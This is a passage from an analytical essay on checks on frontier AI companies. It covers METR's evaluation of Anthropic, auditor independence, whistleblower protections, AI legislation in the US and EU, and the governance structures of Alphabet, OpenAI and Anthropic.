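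Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it left out a doubt that the company had put in writing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, judges from its public version that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

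Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for themselves. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to describe in general terms what was missing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having on those terms. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

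### Governments and whistleblowers

Government testers sometimes have information that private testers lack, such as secret intelligence about how an enemy might misuse a model. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But a government may also be a developer's customer or opponent. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, some people would wonder whether an unfavourable official finding about Claude came from the testers or from politicians.

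Employees can report things that auditors and officials haven't thought to ask about. Suppose 50 engineers know about a secret training run, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will. If fear of losing their jobs or shares cuts each engineer's chance to 1 per cent, the figure falls to 39 per cent. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore make it very hard to keep a secret that many employees know. It helps much less when three executives make a decision in private, because even if each had a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of it coming out would be only 14 per cent. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying rewards, for instance to anyone who reveals computing that a company has left out of its accounts.

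### Who checks the evaluators?

In Gujarat, auditors whom the factories chose and paid reported mostly false readings. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven-week study, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mainly to analyse data. METR doesn't seem to need the fees, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its website.

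Outside evaluators can have personal as well as financial ties to AI developers. Olson reports that many safety research groups employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and take funding from organisations worried about existential risk, and that sceptics consider METR unacceptable as a judge of Anthropic's competitors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR.

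These ties could bias METR in either direction. Friends at Anthropic might make its staff more lenient, while donors who fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming results. In a review published in May, METR told Anthropic that the company had miscounted its own survey. That pleased nobody, so it is some evidence that METR will say unwelcome things. The finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is weaker evidence, because it was alarming for the public but attractive to investors, and it appeared two weeks before the company's shares began trading.

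Honesty doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the officials whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those officials when they cause trouble. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission also has a reason to avoid a quarrel, even if the company doesn't pay it, because it would lose the access that makes its work valuable. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not claimed to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight.

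Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and from level 3 upwards someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would assume the worst. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee them all and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a board oversees the auditors of American public companies.

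The Gujarat trial gives good reason to expect central payment and repeat checks to help. Its other main reform, assigning auditors at random, requires a large pool of them, and very few organisations can yet assess a frontier model. Strict rules about friendships and former employers would shrink the pool further, because most people who understand these systems have worked with the people who build them. For the next few years, the public may have to choose between evaluators who are close to the industry and ones who know much less.

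### What the law requires

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, thinks regulation should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law forbids false or misleading statements about such risks, so a lie in a safety report can lead to a fine, but it doesn't require an independent audit. Developers must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns and may not retaliate against whistleblowers, though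 this protection mainly covers employees who manage the risk of serious incidents.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power to investigate developers directly. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

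In the United States, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which combined independent audits with national rules meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Freedman and Hadfield praised it for creating a market in licensed verifiers. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes this idea. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues compare her version with two newer bills. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

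| | Who would check | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act (revised)** | Independent verification organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verification organisations | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| **SAFE AI Act (draft)** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

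The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's comparison with banks, because a company could not dismiss the evaluators. The evaluators would also test models before internal use, which is where outsiders now see least. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If METR is right about the current pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in three years.

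The other two bills would leave more to private verifiers, so their value would depend on who chose and paid the verifiers. If each developer could hire its own, Congress would be recreating the old system in Gujarat.

### What verification leaves to trust

Readers who see METR's conclusions about Anthropic but not the redacted evidence have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR has less reason to mislead them and a record they can judge more easily. A second evaluator with the same access would help, especially one with different funders and personal ties.

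Even with better access to a company's records, inspectors also can't settle how much risk is acceptable. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from the July models was low. Suppose both had put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000. A company that expects large profits or a patient waiting for a new medicine might reasonably call that low, while someone who expects no benefit might call it far too high.

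Finally, inspectors can check only what a company has already done or is doing now. They can confirm that it followed its own rules when it released a model, but the company may change those rules a month later. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause and OpenAI made its safety requirements easier to relax, and both did so openly, without needing to deceive an auditor.

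## Can a company's legal structure bind it to the public good?

A company's legal structure is harder to change than its safety policy, which managers can rewrite whenever they agree to, because the law governs who appoints the directors, what duties they owe and to whom, and who may sue them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted unusual legal structures, partly to persuade outsiders that profit won't always come first.

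### Why people buy from nonprofits

The nonprofit is the oldest structure of this kind. It may make a profit, but it may not pay that profit to the people who control it. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the law professor Henry Hansmann argued that this rule is most useful where buyers can't judge what they are getting. For example, someone who pays for her mother's nursing home doesn't see what happens there at night. The owner of a for-profit home who cuts the night staff keeps the savings, but a nonprofit's managers can't, so they have less reason to make the cut.

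The rule reduces the temptation to cheat, so the argument doesn't depend on nonprofits attracting kinder people. Under it, the owner of the grain store could still swap the wheat but couldn't keep the proceeds. But managers can get around the rule by paying themselves large salaries or renting the building from a relative. Nonprofits also often struggle to raise money because they can't sell shares.

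Vikram Comondore and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies comparing quality in nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes. In 40 of the studies, every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofit homes, while in three, every one favoured for-profit homes. But the two kinds of home may attract different patients, which makes simple comparisons unreliable.

Atul Gupta and colleagues studied nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within several years. An early version of the study covered 1,674 American homes bought between 2000 and 2017. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, so the researchers used distance to compare patients who were similar except in how likely they were to enter a private equity home. In the version published in 2024, going to one raised a patient's risk of dying by 11 per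 cent. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell.

The 11 per cent applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on distance. Most American nursing homes are run for profit anyway, so the study mainly shows the effect of a stronger profit motive. It is only indirect support for Hansmann, but good evidence that ownership can affect whether patients survive, even in an industry the government inspects.

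An AI developer's customers can't judge its safety, just as a daughter can't judge the night shift, so the same argument for nonprofit status applies. But the ban on taking profits only restrains the desire for money. A nonprofit's managers may still want to build the first very powerful AI system, and in the racing model described earlier, teams may cut corners to win that prize too.

### What a benefit corporation's directors must do

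A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit. It can sell shares and pay dividends. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, explains that directors of such a company in Delaware must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and that public benefit. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

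Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each of the three. They meet their duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. A board that nearly always chose profit could probably pass that test. The form matters mainly because it lets directors turn down a profitable deal for the public's sake without having to argue that shareholders will eventually gain.

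Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance. Together they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2 per cent would be $30 billion, so going public made a lawsuit much easier to bring. But the people the additional purpose is meant to protect cannot sue, and shareholders who can afford to are more likely to complain that the company makes too little profit than that it puts profit first.

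The law also requires a report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit. Anthropic plans to publish one every year. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company assesses its own progress under five headings, and the trust that elects most of its directors adds a closing commentary. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress "on faith".

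Roberto Tallarita, who found little change at the companies that signed the Business Roundtable's statement, argues in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) that even well-meaning founders find it very hard to commit a company to an enforceable social purpose. He also argues that governments could make a fatal mistake by relying on AI companies to regulate themselves.

### Alphabet

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary company. Its shareholders elect the board, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares that carry ten votes each and together give them just over half of the votes. If they agree, they can choose every director and block any change to the charter.

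A company's directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. In practice, courts seldom second-guess a business decision, so a board is largely free to turn down money if it can say that doing so protects the company's reputation. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025, and no outsider had the legal power to stop it from doing so.

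DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and it soon needed more money for computing than donors would give. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Future of Life Institute (2025) criticises the lack of transparency about the cap's size.

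A cap that high hardly changes an investor's incentives. Someone who put in $10 million wants the same things as an ordinary shareholder until her stake is worth $1 billion. The cap mattered more as a promise about the distant future, because the nonprofit would collect most of the gains if AI made OpenAI richer than any company in history.

The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied enormous pressure, and four days later Altman was on his way back, while most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but nearly all the staff were threatening to leave, with jobs waiting at Microsoft, which would have left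 the nonprofit in charge of very little.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would get shares and spend the proceeds on separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment. In an April 2025 public letter, *Not for Private Gain*, AI researchers and experts in law and finance, including at least three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan (Weiss, 2026).

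The attorneys general could intervene because OpenAI was a charity, and American states supervise charities' assets. They changed the conversion but didn't block it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and in October both officials let a revised plan go ahead on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the new benefit corporation and can remove them. It received about 26 per cent of the shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and a committee of the foundation can halt a release.

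Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, tried to stop the conversion in court. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to halt it while his case continued, and the conversion went through with the suit still pending.

The bargain gave the public a safety condition stricter than anything in Delaware's law on benefit corporations, which only requires directors to balance shareholders' interests with those of the public. But it also removed the caps on investors' profits. If OpenAI becomes moderately successful, the foundation's 26 per cent may well be worth more than its claim on profits above the caps would have been. If OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, the foundation will probably have a much smaller share than the original structure would have given it, at a time when everyone else would most need a share.

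The foundation's independence is also uncertain. When the conversion was completed, nearly all of its directors, including Altman, sat on the company's board as well. Directors who have approved a product for the company may not review it impartially for the foundation.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has never been a charity, and an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its board. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it designed the trust to keep the five trustees free of any financial interest in the company. This resembles Hansmann's rule, except that the ban on profiting applies to the people who choose the directors instead of the whole company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

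The trustees of Anthropic's trust can give advice and elect and remove directors, but the IPO filing expressly denies them any authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

Even that power had partly lapsed in 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) worked out who had chosen each director before the share sale. The trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but one of its directors resigned in May, and it had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The shareholders' three included Daniela Amodei and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who normally had the deciding vote in a tie. For about five months, the shareholders' directors could therefore have outvoted the trust's if they had voted together.

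Outsiders had long wondered whether shareholders could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic hadn't said how large. It argued that Anthropic would have published the terms if they had looked good. Amazon and Google might already have held much of the shareholding needed. Even if shareholders never use this power, trustees who know that shareholders can strip them of their powers may take care not to annoy them.

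Anthropic published the terms of its trust agreement in October 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the agreement among 33 documents filed with the registration statement. Publishing them was right, but Anthropic deserves only a little credit for the timing, since American companies generally have to disclose such agreements when they sell shares to the public.

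### The founders' share

The same filing introduced a new power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains what each of Anthropic's five share classes does.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% on general matters, however many shares exist | Yes |
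| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Together, the trust and the founders can therefore choose every director. Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote their single share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

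Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4 per cent of the company, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of that stake. Once they have all done so, the seven founders will own about 2 per cent of Anthropic and still control 50.1 per cent of the general vote. They will be less tempted to put profit before safety than founders who keep everything. But they will still have a financial interest in the company, because at a valuation of $1.5 trillion the shares each of them keeps would be worth over $4 billion.

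Founders and employees together may also be able to overrule the trust, in Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the chief executive and the staff together defeated the board. In 2024 Dario Amodei told TIME that Anthropic's checks and balances made it "much harder for something like that to happen". He may be right, but an arrangement can prevent boardroom crises by making it harder to remove the people in charge.

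A founder might fairly argue that somebody should be able to stop the trustees, since they could be wrong or fall under someone's influence. Employees who understand the technology are a reasonable choice. But they also own shares in the company, so they profit from its success, and they will often agree with the founders who hired them.

### The public benefit fund

Anthropic has also set aside 5 per cent of its shares for a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $75 billion at the same valuation. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company might use the fund to make large gifts to charities or to pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The board may add another 2 per cent of the shares for every 50 per cent the company's value rises above a set baseline. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead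 of IPO* (2026) reports that the fund and earlier pledges would commit about 20 per cent of the company's shares to public benefit.

Few companies have offered to give away so much, but Anthropic owns the fund outright. The company chose this structure instead of a charity because it allows more kinds of giving. It has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Three days after the announcement, it hadn't said who would oversee the fund or receive the money.

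The OpenAI Foundation holds a much larger stake in its company than Anthropic's fund does, and it is a charity, so the attorneys general can object if it misuses its money. Anthropic's fund depends mostly on the board's continued goodwill. The fund is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders want now than of what their successors will have to do. Its value also rises with the company's, so it gives nobody a reason to slow down.

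### The three structures compared

A Delaware company can change its charter only if its board proposes the change and its shareholders then approve it, so whoever chooses the directors also has a large say over the charter.

| | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints the board** | Shareholders, which in practice means Page and Brin | The OpenAI Foundation | The trust appoints most directors, and the founders' share normally decides the rest |
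| **Who can change the rules** | The board and shareholders, if Page and Brin agree | A board chosen by the foundation, with shareholders, under conditions set by two attorneys general | A board mostly chosen by the trust, with the founders; founders and employees can together overrule the trust |
| **What directors owe when mission and revenue conflict** | Duties to shareholders, with wide discretion | The mission alone on safety and security, a balance on everything else | A balance of three interests in no fixed order |
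| **Who can enforce this from outside** | Shareholders | Shareholders and, through the foundation, the attorneys general | Shareholders |

On paper, OpenAI's directors are the most tightly bound when safety is at stake, contrary to what most people would guess from the two companies' reputations.

### Do the structures change what companies do?

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared the same three companies for the AI Now Institute. She concludes that despite their different structures they all follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She argues that they do so because AI costs so much to build that they must keep investors happy. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

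That loss is weaker evidence of financial pressure than it looks. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it could have afforded to lose some customers. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, which it can meet only by growing very fast. Rijo reports that Google can also tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets.

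Lévesque's conclusion is too strong if taken literally, because a single exception refutes it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and suffered heavily for it. Amodei could cite that refusal in his argument with Nathan Calvin. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days while racing its competitors, and Google gave up its drone contract. Each decision could have had a commercial motive, such as keeping staff happy, but if any possible commercial motive counts as support for her conclusion, no conduct could contradict it.

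These exceptions are only weak evidence that the special structures work, though. Google has an ordinary corporate structure, and its employees had no formal vote on the drone contract. At Anthropic, management seems to have made the decision to resist the Pentagon, and the same people might have done so without a trust.

The promises to pause are a better test, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all retreated from them despite having very different structures. If a trust or a controlling nonprofit made a large difference, one would expect the companies that have one to have held to their promises more firmly. Four companies are a small sample, though, and the trustees might have agreed that the old promise had become unwise. A structure may also prevent harm that outsiders never hear about. Still, a more modest version of Lévesque's claim looks right. Apart from Altman's dismissal,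 which was reversed after four days, there is so far little public evidence that these structures have changed a major decision.

*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests one reason a company's legal structure may fail to bind it to the public good. Benefit corporations and similar structures protect directors from shareholders who sue, campaign or vote for higher profits. But in private AI companies, the greater threat to the mission may come from others who can put pressure on the board without a vote. At OpenAI, these were employees who could leave and a business partner ready to hire them. Suppliers of chips and computing can also apply pressure, because AI developers depend on them.

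### Insulation and accountability

Anthropic told its public shareholders in its filing that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote". Whether this is good for the public depends on what the shareholders would have done with more voting power.

Most shareholders would probably have wanted more profit, sooner. A board that can ignore them is freer to delay a model or lose a contract. Hart and Zingales saw a danger that buyers who care only about money would take over conscientious companies, and this structure prevents that. But the board can just as easily ignore shareholders who want more caution. If investors learned that Anthropic was hiding a serious danger, they could sell their shares or sue, but they couldn't vote the founders out.

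Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Over three years, companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of unusually promising companies can probably insist on keeping control, which would explain at least part of the gap. Shareholder returns also don't measure how the companies affected the public.

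When a company is insulated from its shareholders, the question becomes whether the people who hold power in their place can be trusted. At Anthropic these are seven founders, who answer to no one outside the company for how they use their power, and a group of trustees who choose their own successors. When the company filed, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees are distinguished, and because they own no shares, they have less reason than most to favour profit. But they may find it hard to contradict engineers about whether a model is dangerous, particularly if most of what they know about it comes from the company.

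OpenAI's restructuring suggests that independent legal oversight could help. The attorneys general won their concessions because they had legal authority over the company's assets, owned no shares, and couldn't be dismissed by anyone at OpenAI. Anthropic could give an outside body similar power, for instance by letting a public official enforce the trust agreement. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, had held as much formal power over an AI company as any outsider is likely to get. In an article quoted by TIME, they concluded that society must not leave the roll-out of AI under the sole control of private companies.
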